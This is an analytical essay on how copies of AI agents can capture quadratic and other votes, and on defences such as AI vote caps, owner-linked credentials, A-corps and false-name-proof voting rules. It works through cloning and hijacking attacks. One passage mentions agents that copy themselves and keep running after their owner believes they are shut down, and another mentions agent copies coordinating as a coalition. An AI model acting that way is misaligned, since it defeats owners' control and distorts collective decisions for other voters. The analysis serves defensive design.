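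| Source of the copies' credits | Votes from k copies | Votes from 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 credits, divided among the copies | 10√k | 316 |
| 100 fresh credits for each copy | 10k | 10,000 |
| 100 credits, pooled by the owner | 10 | 10 |

### Outvoting a thousand agents for $50

Suppose 1,000 honest agents, each with a different owner, receive 100 credits each and spend them all on opposing the same proposal. Each agent casts 10 votes, for a total of 10,000. An operator who registers 1,001 copies of her own agent gets 10,010 votes and wins. At 5 cents a copy, this costs her $50.05, and she needs no stake in the organisation.

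The price of 5 cents a copy is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. At 50 cents a copy she would pay about $500, and at $5 a copy about $5,000. Her bill also grows with the electorate, so outvoting 10,000 honest agents would cost ten times as much.

The number of copies she needs does not depend on the size of the allowance. If every agent received 10,000 credits, each would cast 100 votes and she would still need 1,001 copies. Another voting curve would not help either, because it would change the votes of honest agents and copies by the same factor. A simple majority vote with one vote per agent is equally vulnerable. In this example, the attack succeeds because the system gives votes to anyone who registers, not because of the quadratic rule.

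The voting rule does matter when the ballot has several proposals. Suppose the honest agents divide their credits equally among four proposals, while the operator cares about only one.

| Rule | Votes from 1,000 honest agents on that proposal | Votes from each copy | Copies needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one vote on each proposal | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | $50.05 |
| Quadratic voting | 5,000 | 10 | 501 | $25.05 |
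| One credit, one vote | 25,000 | 100 | 251 | $12.55 |

Quadratic voting lets voters concentrate their credits on the issues that matter most to them, which halves the price of the attack. A flat price of one credit per vote would make the attack cheaper still.

These examples assume that all the honest agents oppose the operator, which is the hardest case for her. If 600 of them vote against a proposal and 400 vote for it, each spending 100 credits, the difference is 2,000 votes, and 201 copies can reverse the result for about $10. Low turnout also helps her. Xia and colleagues cite an average participation rate of 6.3% in DAOs. If only 63 of the 1,000 agents voted, 64 copies would outvote them for $3.20. But agents may well vote more often than people do, and Xia and colleagues list higher turnout among the possible benefits of using them.

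Other owners could defend themselves by registering copies too. Each copy costs 5 cents and gets 100 credits, enough for 10 votes, so anyone can buy 200 votes for a dollar, and the side that spends more on copies wins. Everyone would be paying for copies that do nothing except vote, which is the contest of voting-clones that Shulman and Bostrom wanted to prevent.

An owner might also gain votes without intending to cheat. Many people will run several copies of an agent because they have a lot of work for it, and if each copy registers separately, each receives an allowance. A system therefore can't treat a large number of similar agents as proof of fraud, but it would be just as wrong to let them decide the result.

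Extra identities can also distort delegated voting, even when they bring no voting credits. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar, 2024) models participants who know each other only by pseudonyms and so delegate their votes at random. If one party controls 900 of the 1,000 identities that accept delegated votes, it can expect to receive about 90% of those votes.

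That party may then hold a majority by itself, which makes the more popular option less likely to win. Suppose each voter prefers that option with probability 0.6. With 101 independent voters of equal weight, it wins about 98% of the time. When one voter holds most of the votes, the option wins only 60% of the time, because that voter alone decides the result. Gersbach and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding delegation where such an attack is possible.

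### Inference and observation

The case against voting by copyable agents rests so far on calculation. The research literature seems to contain no experiment or incident in which copies of an AI agent captured a quadratic vote, though one may have happened without researchers writing about it. Xia and colleagues describe the manipulation of governance by colluding agents as "completely unexplored". They discuss five AI systems for governance, none of which has run in a working DAO with real stakes.

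The existing experiments do not test whether copies of an agent can capture a quadratic vote. Kaesberg tested simple, approval, ranked and cumulative voting, but not quadratic voting. In the most systematic test that Xia and colleagues describe, Capponi and colleagues had agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agents largely agreed with the actual outcomes, which suggests that an organisation could not easily recognise agents by how they vote, but nobody in the test tried to capture the result.

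Johnson's simulation comes closer to an attack, with 100 agents reviewing contributions over 500 rounds. In the harsher of its two scenarios, 20 agents are malicious and another 10 earn trust in order to exploit it later. Under Johnson's protocol, 80.7% of the accepted material was good, compared with 74.0% under an unweighted majority vote. Giving more weight to agents with a good record seems to help against a limited number of bad ones. But the simulated population is fixed, so an attacker cannot add identities, and Johnson leaves analyzing Sybil attacks to later work.

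The evidence is better for one part of the attack, registering agents in bulk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. It warns that an agent with many identities could overwhelm any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. The Moltbook case shows that agents can far outnumber their owners, but Moltbook did not hold a quadratic vote, so the case doesn't show whether anyone would use extra agents to win one.

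An attacker may also need fewer copies than in the examples above if agents talk before they vote, because the copies can influence honest voters as well as outnumber them. *Risks and Controls* describes work by Cui and Du on debates among agents, in which an attacker controls a minority whose confident arguments pull the rest towards her chosen answer. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) raises a related concern about questions of fact, where reports from many copies can look like independent confirmation.

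### A cap on the AI share of votes

One proposed safeguard is to limit how much of the vote AI agents can hold in total. Xia and colleagues express it as

W_AI ≤ τ × W_all,

where W_AI is the combined voting weight of all AI agents, W_all is the combined weight of all voters, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the organisation chooses. If τ is 0.1 and people cast 9,000 votes, agents can have at most 1,000. According to Xia and colleagues, no DAO currently enforces such a limit.

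To apply the cap, the organisation must be able to tell which voters are agents. An operator who knows about the cap has a reason to register her copies as people. Suppose she gets 1,000 copies past the check, each with 10 votes. The organisation now counts 19,000 human votes, so it raises the limit on declared agents from 1,000 votes to 2,111. The official AI share is still 10%, but agents actually hold 12,111 of the 21,111 votes, or 57%.

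Xia and colleagues therefore conclude that a cap depends on an identity system that stops one operator from posing as many voters. An organisation might need less than that if it treated everyone without a proof-of-personhood credential as an agent, because the operator would then need a credential for each copy she wanted to pass off as a person. But Bennett and colleagues warn that when millions of dollars are at stake, a rich attacker can buy such credentials for much less than the vote is worth to her.

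Even a perfect test for telling people from agents would not reveal how many owners the agents have. Suppose 100 honest agents have 1,000 votes, exactly the cap in the example, and one operator adds 900 copies that have another 9,000. If the organisation scales down all the agents' votes to fit under the cap, the honest agents keep 100 votes and the operator gets 900. The cap still protects the human voters, but the operator now controls nine-tenths of the agents' share. If all the voters are agents, as on a panel of language models, no cap below 100% can be met.

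## The view that votes should be tied to an accountable owner

Starting another copy of an agent does not create another person with a stake in the decision. On this view, the voter should therefore be the owner, regardless of how many copies the owner runs. The splitting argument depends on taking a separate square root for each copy, so it fails if the system takes one root per owner.

### Adding before taking the root

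An owner who gives 4 of her 100 credits to each of 25 agents gets 50 votes if the system takes the square root for each agent separately. If it first adds up what her agents have spent, she gets √100 = 10, the same as with a single agent.

Squaring the total shows where the other 40 votes come from. For two agents that spend w₁ and w₂ credits,

(√w₁ + √w₂)² = w₁ + w₂ + 2√(w₁w₂).

When the agents' credits are pooled, the square of the total vote is only w₁ + w₂, so the last term is the gain from counting the agents separately. Every pair of agents adds such a term. Twenty-five agents with 4 credits each form 300 pairs, and each pair adds 8, for a gain of 2,400. The square of the total vote therefore rises from 100 to 2,500, and the total itself rises from 10 votes to 50.

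The system can pool votes while the ballot is still open by keeping a running count of each owner's votes on an issue and pricing the next vote accordingly. Her first agent pays 1 + 3 = 4 credits for two votes, and her second pays 5 + 7 = 12 for two more. The four votes cost 16 credits, the same as a single agent would pay. At these prices, 50 votes from 25 agents would cost 2,500 credits, which she doesn't have.

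The credit allowance must also belong to the owner. The next table shows how many votes an owner with 25 agents gets, depending on who receives the credits and where the system takes the square root.

| Who receives 100 credits | One root for each agent | One root for each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner | 50 | 10 |
| Each agent | 250 | 50 |

A system that adds up spending by owner but still gives every agent a separate allowance leaves the owner with five times the votes she should have.

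An owner's agents may also vote on opposite sides, for instance because they serve different departments of a company. The system can then take the square root of the total credits spent on each side and subtract one from the other. If the company's agents spend 64 credits for a proposal and 36 against it, the company casts 8 − 6 = 2 votes in favour.

None of this is hard to compute. The hard part is finding out which agents have the same owner.

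### Thin and thick identity

Courts face the same difficulty when an agent causes harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up her home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's, and nobody can tell which agent was responsible.

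Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity links each of an agent's acts to a responsible human, much as banking rules link each account to a customer. Thick identity separates agents from one another, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise an agent directly, for example by confiscating the funds it controls. They think the law needs both, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

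Pooling credits by owner requires only that each agent can be traced to its owner. If all 18 copies trace back to one user, their credits go into one total, and nobody has to decide whether they are one agent or 18. This avoids the problem Xia and colleagues ran into when they tried to define a unique agent by its model, operator and capabilities.

Thick identity would produce a different list of voters. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty, whom outsiders can't tell apart. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both are satisfied when either gets what she wants, the law must treat them as one agent, because otherwise they will arrange for one to take the blame while the other keeps doing wrong.

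Applied to a vote, this test would count two copies as one voter if they pursue the same goal and as two if their goals differ. That seems fair in principle, but an organiser would have to know the agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that behaviour is a poor guide to goals, since two copies can act alike while pursuing different ones.

### A company that agents run

They propose solving both problems with a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own an A-corp and must disclose their ownership, while AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

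A managing agent receives a private cryptographic key, and the law treats whatever it signs with that key as an act of the company. The managing agent can also issue limited tokens to other agents. One copy might get a token for reading network settings, and another a token for purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop checks the signature against a public registry and does not need to know how many agents are involved.

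The manager could give each of 25 copies a token to spend 4 credits. Every ballot would carry the company's identifier, so the system could add up the company's credits before taking the square root. Starting another copy would add no credits, because a copy can spend only what the company lets it use.

A-corps do not exist yet. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt them voluntarily, since some owners and some of their trading partners prefer not to be traceable. They want the law to eventually require registration for agents that deal with the public. The organiser of a vote has an easier job than a legislator because she can refuse to count unregistered agents' ballots, even though she can't stop those agents from doing harm elsewhere.

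### Registering a thousand companies

An owner might respond by registering a thousand A-corps instead of a thousand agents. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues call this unlikely because each new company would add registration and capital costs and make the business harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing from doing so, whereas it would have a reason to create them if each one came with 100 voting credits.

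If the system gives each A-corp one allowance, the price of registering a company becomes the new cost per identity, c. If registration costs $100, an attacker who wants to outvote 1,000 honest voters with equal allowances needs 1,001 companies, for a total of $100,100. At 5 cents a copy, the same attack cost $50.05. A $100 registration fee might be enough to protect a small online community, but probably not a treasury worth millions.

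The argument for thick identity does not help here either. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to settle on a coherent set of goals, because a manager that shares its key with an agent with different goals may lose the company's money. This would keep agents with different goals apart. But it gives two companies with the same goal no reason to merge, and those are the companies a voting system needs to detect.

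The better response is to pool credits by owner instead of by company, using the owners the registry would list. If 25 people own an A-corp in equal parts and it spends 100 credits, the system can assign 4 credits to each of them. Together they get 50 votes, which is the intended result for 25 people under quadratic voting. But one owner who persuades 24 acquaintances to hold shares in their names would get the same 50 votes.

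Arbel and colleagues would not normally reveal an A-corp's owner to everyone who deals with it. They compare this to a payment card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. For pooling, the organiser needs to know whether two companies have the same owner, but she doesn't need the owner's name. Both companies could, for instance, carry the same code.

A known owner can also be fined. Suppose investigators catch one false identity in a hundred and fine its owner $1,000. Each false identity then costs her an average of $10 in fines on top of the registration fee. Even with a fee of 5 cents a copy, the attack on 1,000 honest voters costs about $10,000.

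Limited liability weakens this threat, because a company with $5 in its account can lose only $5. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as an incentive to register, but they would let courts reach the owner's own assets when a company has too little capital or serves as cover for fraud. A thousand companies set up to win a vote would plainly be cover for fraud.

### From a person's credential to an agent's

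The registry still needs a way to tell people apart. To counter Sybil attacks, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends limiting each person to one root credential and giving every agent a credential that links it to a person. Together, these measures let other agents and systems see when several agents belong to the same person.

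In a vote, the chain would work as follows:

1. An issuer checks that a person has not registered before and gives her a root credential.
2. She uses it to sign a statement that a certain agent may vote for her, perhaps with a spending limit and an end date.
3. The agent submits this statement with its ballot.
4. The voting system checks the signatures, finds the owner's code number and adds the credits to her total.

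The second step cannot be used to count voters without the first. In *Position*, South et al. (2025) argue for authenticated delegation from people to agents through websites' existing login systems. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine delegation with a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its behaviour and a cryptographic identifier. They assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost.

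The two fingerprints are meant to reveal an agent that has secretly switched to another model, so a thousand unmodified copies of one agent would all pass. The delegation layer links each agent to a human, but Ramil and colleagues let people keep the identifiers they already use, such as an ordinary web login, and one person can have several of those. Delegation by itself therefore shows that somebody is responsible for an agent, but not that two agents have different owners.

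### Services that already count by person

World, an identity company that Sam Altman co-founded, has the nearest thing to a working chain. It uses the Orb, a device that scans irises, to check that each person is unique. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, a toolkit for agents, which The Defiant covered in *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. A verified person registers her agent's wallet in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain that links wallets to people. Browserbase, which supplies web browsers to agents, lists Orb verification as a requirement and describes the registration as a single transaction.

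The search company Exa already pools usage by owner in the free trials it offers to agents with a verified human behind them. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, it counts usage by an anonymous number for each person rather than by wallet, so two agents with the same owner draw on the same quota. A quadratic voting system would keep this shared counter and raise the price of each further vote by an owner's agents.

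World also tested the idea in a hat promotion, described in Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Agents could find an online shop, apply a discount and order one of 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified person. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500, and running extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats. This shows that the counting works when little is at stake, but it is a weak test against fraud because few people would pay a stranger for the right to buy a hat.

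Other companies are working on credentials for business and finance. *Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics* (Jadhav, 2026) describes credentials that link a company to the people authorised to act for it and can extend that authority to agents. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a trial in which agents present a reusable identity credential when they propose a payment. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has brought its own checks to banks. None of these services counts votes, and a credential for companies would still let someone who owns five companies appear five times.

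Organisers also have no common system to adopt. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) announces a proposed community group on an agent identity registry protocol, so that work is at a very early stage. *Risks and Controls* compares agent credentials today to website security before Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic issuer of certificates that nearly everyone came to use. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no issuer has that kind of trust.

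It also points out that a decentralised system has no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. This should matter less in voting, because a credential for a single ballot only has to last until the ballot closes.

### Votes that follow shares

The AI representatives for fund investors that Fulay and colleagues propose are tied to owners in a different way. An investor with sᵢ dollars in the fund has the weight

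vᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ),

and the fund multiplies this by her representative's estimate of how likely she is to support a proposal. If she has $2,500 in a fund of $1 million, her weight is 0.25%. With an estimate of 0.8, she adds 0.2 percentage points to the support.

When votes are proportional to shares, an investor who splits $2,500 among several accounts gains no extra weight, so the fund doesn't need to know that the accounts have one owner. An investor with $250,000 has a hundred times her weight, whereas under a square-root rule he would have ten times. Tying votes to shares therefore makes copies harmless without any identity check, but it doesn't reduce the relative weight of large stakes, which is why people want quadratic voting.

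Fulay and colleagues also raise problems that pooling cannot solve. A model may predict some groups' views less accurately than others', and investors who leave everything to their representatives may stop paying attention. Fulay and colleagues consider it essential that an investor can authorise her representative and hold it to account. Even if an owner has the right number of votes, her agent may cast them for something she opposes.

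### Rented credentials and colluding owners

Bennett and colleagues warn that a rich attacker can buy personhood credentials, and this applies to the whole chain. Suppose people rent out their credentials for $20 per vote. An attacker who faces 1,000 opponents with equal allowances can outvote them by renting 1,001 credentials from outsiders for $20,020. If she rents from her opponents instead, each deal removes a vote against her and adds one for her, so she needs only 501 credentials, which cost $10,020.

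Delegation could make it easier to rent out a credential. According to Unchained, a user connects an agent through AgentKit by linking her proof of humanity, creating an access key and giving the key to the agent. Someone renting out her credential could presumably link a stranger's agent in the same way and then have nothing more to do. Farming works similarly, except that the organiser of the fraud recruits people to register and keeps control of their credentials.

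Defenders of owner-based voting can answer that the attacker now has to find a real person for each extra vote, which is slower and riskier than starting another program. People would also hesitate to hand over a credential they use for banking. And if the system lets owners change their agents' votes until the ballot closes, a buyer can't be sure of getting the votes she paid for. I expect these measures to raise the price of a rented vote but not to stop the trade.

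An attacker may not need the owner's consent. *Risks and Controls* notes that she can also run a Sybil attack by compromising other people's agents. Each hijacked agent votes with a valid credential from a different owner, so pooling votes by owner does not help. The owners can repair the damage only if they see how their agents voted in time to object.

Owners can also cooperate without any false identities. Suppose 25 owners have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different proposal. Alone, each could cast 10 votes for her own. If they all agree to put 4 credits behind each of the 25 proposals, every proposal gets 25 × 2 = 50 votes. Each owner's proposal would get the same 50 votes if she split her credits among 25 false identities.

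Such a deal is harder to arrange than a split among copies, since it needs 25 people who trust one another. A secret ballot makes it harder still, because nobody can prove that she voted as agreed. Agents might weaken that protection if owners can show each other the instructions they gave. No identity check can prevent the deal, and it isn't obvious that an organiser should want to. To the organiser, it looks the same as 25 people who support all the proposals.

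### Privacy, exclusion and missing owners

Pooling means somebody can see which agents have the same owner. A service can do this without learning the owner's name if it uses an anonymous number, as in AgentBook. But if the owner has the same number everywhere, anyone who compares records from several votes can piece together her opinions, and a single mistake may reveal who she is. A separate number for each organisation would limit this and would be enough for most purposes, because credits have to be added up only within one organisation's votes.

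Exclusion is harder to fix, because some people will not let a company scan their eyes and others live far from the nearest Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up.

A low rate of registration also makes a vote easier to capture. If only 200 of an organisation's 1,000 members have credentials, an attacker needs 201 credentials to win instead of 1,001. Exa can be lenient because an agent without a verified owner pays for its searches. If a voting system offered the same alternative, it would be selling votes to anyone with enough wallets.

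Some agents have no owner whom a registry could name. *Risks and Controls* observes that commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but nobody can do this for agents that people run on their own machines. It also considers agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running after their owner believes she has shut them down. Supporters of this view reply that an agent without an owner has no vote. That seems acceptable for a runaway program. It is less fair to someone who runs an agent on her own computer because she doesn't want to depend on a large company, though she could still vote if the issuer of her own credential let her delegate to any key she chose.

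Owner-based voting makes little sense for panels of language models. In *MALLM* and Mixture-of-Models, one research team runs every agent, so pooling votes by owner would reduce the panel to a single voter. The agents vote because several attempts at a question may give a better answer than one, not because they represent anybody's interests. Whether another copy should get a vote therefore depends on what it adds to the answer.

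### Could a copy be a voter in its own right?

So far, we have assumed that only the owner has interests and that the agent just carries out her wishes. Shulman and Bostrom start from the possibility that digital minds could have interests of their own, and even stronger claims to resources and influence than humans have. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes their principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If copies of an agent were such beings, giving their votes to an owner would be like giving an employer her staff's votes.

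Giving each copy a full vote would cause the opposite problem. *Questions about and Objections to* quotes a passage in which Shulman and Bostrom stress how quickly and exactly software can reproduce. It argues that they conflate the claim that one digital mind could benefit more from resources than any human with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by sheer number. Only the second claim matters for copied voters, because even if no copy deserves more than one vote, whoever can pay for the most copies will win.

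*Ideas wanted*, an older forum post from researchers at Bostrom's institute, asks which features of democracy, such as equal votes, legitimacy and stability, could survive in a world of copyable minds. One vote per copy would formally preserve equality, but it is hard to see how a government could remain legitimate or stable if its opponents could create a majority by making copies.

Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that copies might share the original's voting power avoids this. If an original with 10 votes made 24 copies, each of the 25 would have 0.4 votes. This seems right on the day of copying, when all 25 want the same things, but much less so ten years later if they have led separate lives and disagree about most questions, because each is then a separate person with less than half a vote. A society could give copies a full vote after a waiting period, as it does with children, but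 a candidate could start a million copies and wait.

Another option is to guarantee humans a share of the vote. The *Summary* describes a similar compromise over resources, in which digital minds receive most of society's resources and humans keep some. This could leave both better off, because a society with many digital minds would produce far more. A guaranteed human share of the vote would work like the cap on the AI share, and would also leave open how to divide the remaining votes among the copies.

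Arbel and colleagues avoid taking a position on whether AI agents are conscious, and an organiser can do the same for votes that agents cast on instructions. If an owner tells a thousand copies to support a proposal, their ballots express her wishes, even if the copies have wishes too, so pooling the ballots takes nothing from the copies. Pooling would wrong them only if they had interests of their own and could vote as they chose.

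## The view that the voting rule should make extra identities useless

Tying votes to owners works only if somebody can check who the owners are. An alternative is to choose a voting rule that makes extra identities useless. This is appealing for votes among software agents because the organiser would not have to find out which of them are copies. Such rules exist, but when identities are easy to obtain, their outcomes depend only weakly on what the voters want.

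Most of these rules give each identity one vote instead of a budget of credits, so they also lack the measure of how much people care that quadratic voting is meant to provide.

### Why any disagreement leads to a coin toss

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting votes under extra identities, whatever her preferences and however the others vote. Simple majority fails this test, because a voter on the losing side of a 5–4 vote can win by adding two identities. A rule satisfies participation if no voter can do better by abstaining than by casting her one vote. It is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that swapping two options' names swaps their chances of winning.

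With two options, these three requirements leave very little choice of voting rule. Suppose A and B each have at least one vote. Participation means that another vote for A can't lower A's chance of winning. False-name-proofness means that it can't raise A's chance either, because an existing supporter of A would then cast it under a second name. A's chance is therefore the same for all such vote totals. Neutrality makes it one half when each option has one vote, so the organiser has to toss a coin even if 100 agents vote for A and one votes for B.

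In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) found all the neutral rules that meet these requirements for any number of options. With some fixed probability, each rule picks an option at random and ignores the ballots. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin decides.

Even the most responsive of these rules, which never ignores the ballots, performs poorly with three options. If 100 agents all rank A first, B second and C third, A wins only two-thirds of the time, because B is drawn against C one time in three. If one agent moves B above A, A and B win equally often.

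### Removing the element of chance

An organiser might accept a weaker guarantee to get a rule that doesn't rely on chance. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) require only that nobody gains by submitting the same ballot again under other names. They prove that no neutral rule without randomness can meet even this requirement if voters may rank the options in any order.

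Their proof begins with a voter who casts her ballot a second time under another name. By false-name-proofness, she likes the new result no better than the old one. By participation, the second identity, which has the same preferences, likes the new result at least as much as the old one. Since no voter is indifferent between two options, a repeated ballot never changes the result.

Voters' names therefore don't matter either, because adding a voter's double and then removing the original doesn't change the result. Suppose there are two options and two voters, one for A and one for B. Swapping the names of the options produces the same two ballots, so the winner must stay the same. But neutrality requires the winner to change, which is a contradiction.

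Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that more is possible when voters choose a set of items, such as projects to fund, and adding an item a voter likes always improves the set for her. One rule that works under these conditions counts each distinct ballot only once and accepts the items that appear on more than half of those ballots. A thousand copies that submit identical ballots would count as one voter, which seems to be what a vote among agents needs.

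This protection disappears if the copies vary their ballots. Suppose one honest voter wants only a park, another wants only a library, and an attacker wants only a bridge. Each project is on one ballot out of three, so none passes. The attacker then adds one ballot for the bridge and the park and another for the bridge and the library. The bridge is now on three of the five ballots and passes, while the other projects are on two each and fail. To prevent this, the organiser would have to discount ballots that are similar but not identical, which is a different remedy with its own difficulties.

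### A rule for identities that cost something

These impossibility results assume that extra identities are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) let every voter cast one vote for free and charge her c for each additional vote. They measure c as a share of what winning is worth to her. If an extra identity costs $1 and she would gain $10,000 from winning, c is 0.0001.

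An extra vote is then worth casting only if it raises her chance of winning by more than c. The rule therefore has to make sure that no extra vote does. If both options have some support, the leading option wins with probability

min(1, ½ + c × margin),

where the margin is the difference between the two vote totals. If only one option has any votes, it wins with certainty. The next table gives A's chance of winning when c is 0.15.

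| Votes for B | 1 vote for A | 2 votes for A | 3 votes for A | 4 votes for A | 5 votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Each vote beyond a tie raises an option's chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points, which equals c, the cost of an extra vote. No neutral rule that satisfies participation and false-name-proofness can do better, because it must give a tied option a chance of one half and can add at most c for each vote beyond the tie.

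The leader is certain to win once the margin reaches 1/(2c), which is 5 votes at c = 0.1 and 5,000 votes at c = 0.0001. The next table shows what happens when 600 agents vote for a proposal and 400 vote against it, if every voter would gain $10,000 from winning.

| Cost of an identity | c | Lead needed for a certain win | Chance that the 600 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 100% |
| $10 | 0.001 | 500 | 70% |
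| $1 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 52% |
| 5 cents | 0.000005 | 100,000 | 50.1% |

When each copy costs 5 cents, the rule stops anyone from buying the result with extra identities, but it gives the majority almost no advantage.

Wagman and Conitzer also prove that if c stays fixed while the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1. This is because the margin that guarantees victory stays the same while the typical lead grows. With c at 0.0001 and 60% support for one option, about 25,000 voters produce a lead of 5,000. If voters are equally likely to prefer either option, the typical lead is about the square root of their number, so it takes around 25 million voters to produce the same lead. But larger organisations tend to have more at stake, which lowers c.

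The organiser needs only a lower bound on voters' costs, but since c is a share of what winning is worth, the bound has to hold for the voter with the most to gain. Suppose the organiser sets c at 0.0001 because she believes that nobody has more than $10,000 at stake, but an attacker stands to gain $1 million. Each $1 identity then raises the attacker's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $100 to the attacker. The attacker's gain may also come from outside the vote, for instance from a bet on a token's price, where the organiser can't see it.

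For three options, Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule, assuming that every option has at least one vote and that voters care only whether their favourite wins. For four or more, they give an upper bound on the favourite's chance of winning and a way to compute a rule for a particular case.

### Set-up costs and rising fees

The first copy of an agent may cost much more than the thousandth, because the operator has to write the program that registers them. In a later article, Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, allow for this. Let C(t) be the total cost of having t identities, again as a share of what winning is worth. If each further identity is cheaper than the last, a leader with x votes against y wins with probability

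½ + C(x) − C(y).

This holds as long as x votes would not be enough for certain victory over a single opposing vote.

Suppose the program costs $1,000, each extra identity costs another $1, and winning is worth $10,000. When both sides have at least two votes, C(x) and C(y) both include the $1,000, so it cancels out. The 600 agents in the example still win only 52% of the time, the same as if the program were free. A shared cost therefore helps as little here as it did against splitting tokens.

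Fees that rise with each identity don't help much either. The 2014 article shows that the best rule under such fees depends only on the price of the first extra identity. If the first costs $1 and the tenth costs $1,000, the 600 agents again win 52% of the time. The rule has to guard against many voters each adding one cheap identity, so the high price of the tenth makes no difference.

### Supporters who share the cost

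Wagman and Conitzer's first rule stops a single voter from gaining from extra identities, but a group of voters can still profit. Suppose an extra identity costs c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2–2. If A's two supporters each add a vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter pays 0.15 but gains 0.30, because each extra vote helps both of them.

To prevent this, each vote must have even less effect on the result. If k supporters split the cost of an extra vote, each pays only c/k, so the vote must raise their chance of winning by no more than c/k. The best rule that resists such coalitions starts from a tie and adds c/k to the leader's chance each time the leader goes from k votes to k + 1. The next table compares the two rules at c = 0.15.

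| Votes for A and B | A's chance if voters act alone | A's chance if supporters share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3–1 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 5–1 | 100% | 81.25% |
| 5–2 | 95% | 66.25% |
| 5–4 | 65% | 53.75% |

A large electorate no longer solves the problem. The steps add up to roughly c times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, so a lead matters only relative to the size of the opposition. At c = 0.1, a two-to-one majority wins about 57% of the time, whether it consists of 200 agents or 2 million.

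Wagman and Conitzer calculate how often the coalition rule picks the minority's choice as the electorate grows. If support for each option lies between one-third and two-thirds, the rule does so at least 40% of the time at c = 0.1, and at least 49% at c = 0.01. In closer races, with support between 10/21 and 11/21, it does so at least 49.9% of the time at c = 0.01, which is almost the same as choosing at random.

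Whether copies count as a coalition depends on who pays and who benefits. If one owner pays for a thousand copies and collects all the winnings, she is one voter with a thousand identities, and the first rule is enough. If a thousand customers use copies of the same agent and each stands to gain $10,000, they are a coalition. They can split the price of a $1 identity, paying a tenth of a cent each, and under the first rule that identity would be worth $1 to each of them.

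Copies that manage separate funds for the same owner are a less obvious case. The owner cares about the total gain across the funds, so an organiser who sets c from one fund's gain would set it far too high.

The coalition model also assumes that members can commit to paying their share. People often find this difficult, since each would like the others to pay. Copies with the same model and instructions might find it easier because each has good reason to expect the others to act as it does.

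### Voting in proportion to stake

A rule of one token, one vote already makes extra identities useless, because splitting tokens among identities adds no votes. Copying an agent doesn't copy its tokens, so the organiser doesn't need to check identities or toss a coin.

The drawback is that voting power depends on capital. Suppose one holder has 600 tokens and would gain $10 from a proposal, while 400 people with one token each would lose $10 each. The proposal passes by 600 votes to 400, even though it does $4,000 of damage for a gain of $10. Quadratic voting would prevent this if each person had one identity. An organisation can't get the same protection by changing how votes scale with tokens. Mohan, Khezr and Berg showed that no rule based only on balances can favour small holders and also stop people from gaining votes by splitting their tokens across free identities.

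Capturing a vote may also take less capital than it seems. Bennett and colleagues list several ways to gain control of tokens without buying a majority, such as borrowing them or persuading large inactive holders to vote. If holders vote with only 5% of an organisation's 10 million tokens, a newcomer can match all their votes with 500,000 tokens, which she needs to control only when the system takes its snapshot of balances.

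Ideally, a voting rule would resist splitting and also reflect how much people care. In *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, Lenzi (2024) proposes a rule in which voters deposit money behind the options and get some or all of it back after the vote, depending on the result. The system converts the deposits into votes and divides those votes by 1.5 raised to the power of the number of ballots, so each additional ballot weakens all of them. Lenzi argues that a voter with several accounts therefore loses at least as much as she gains.

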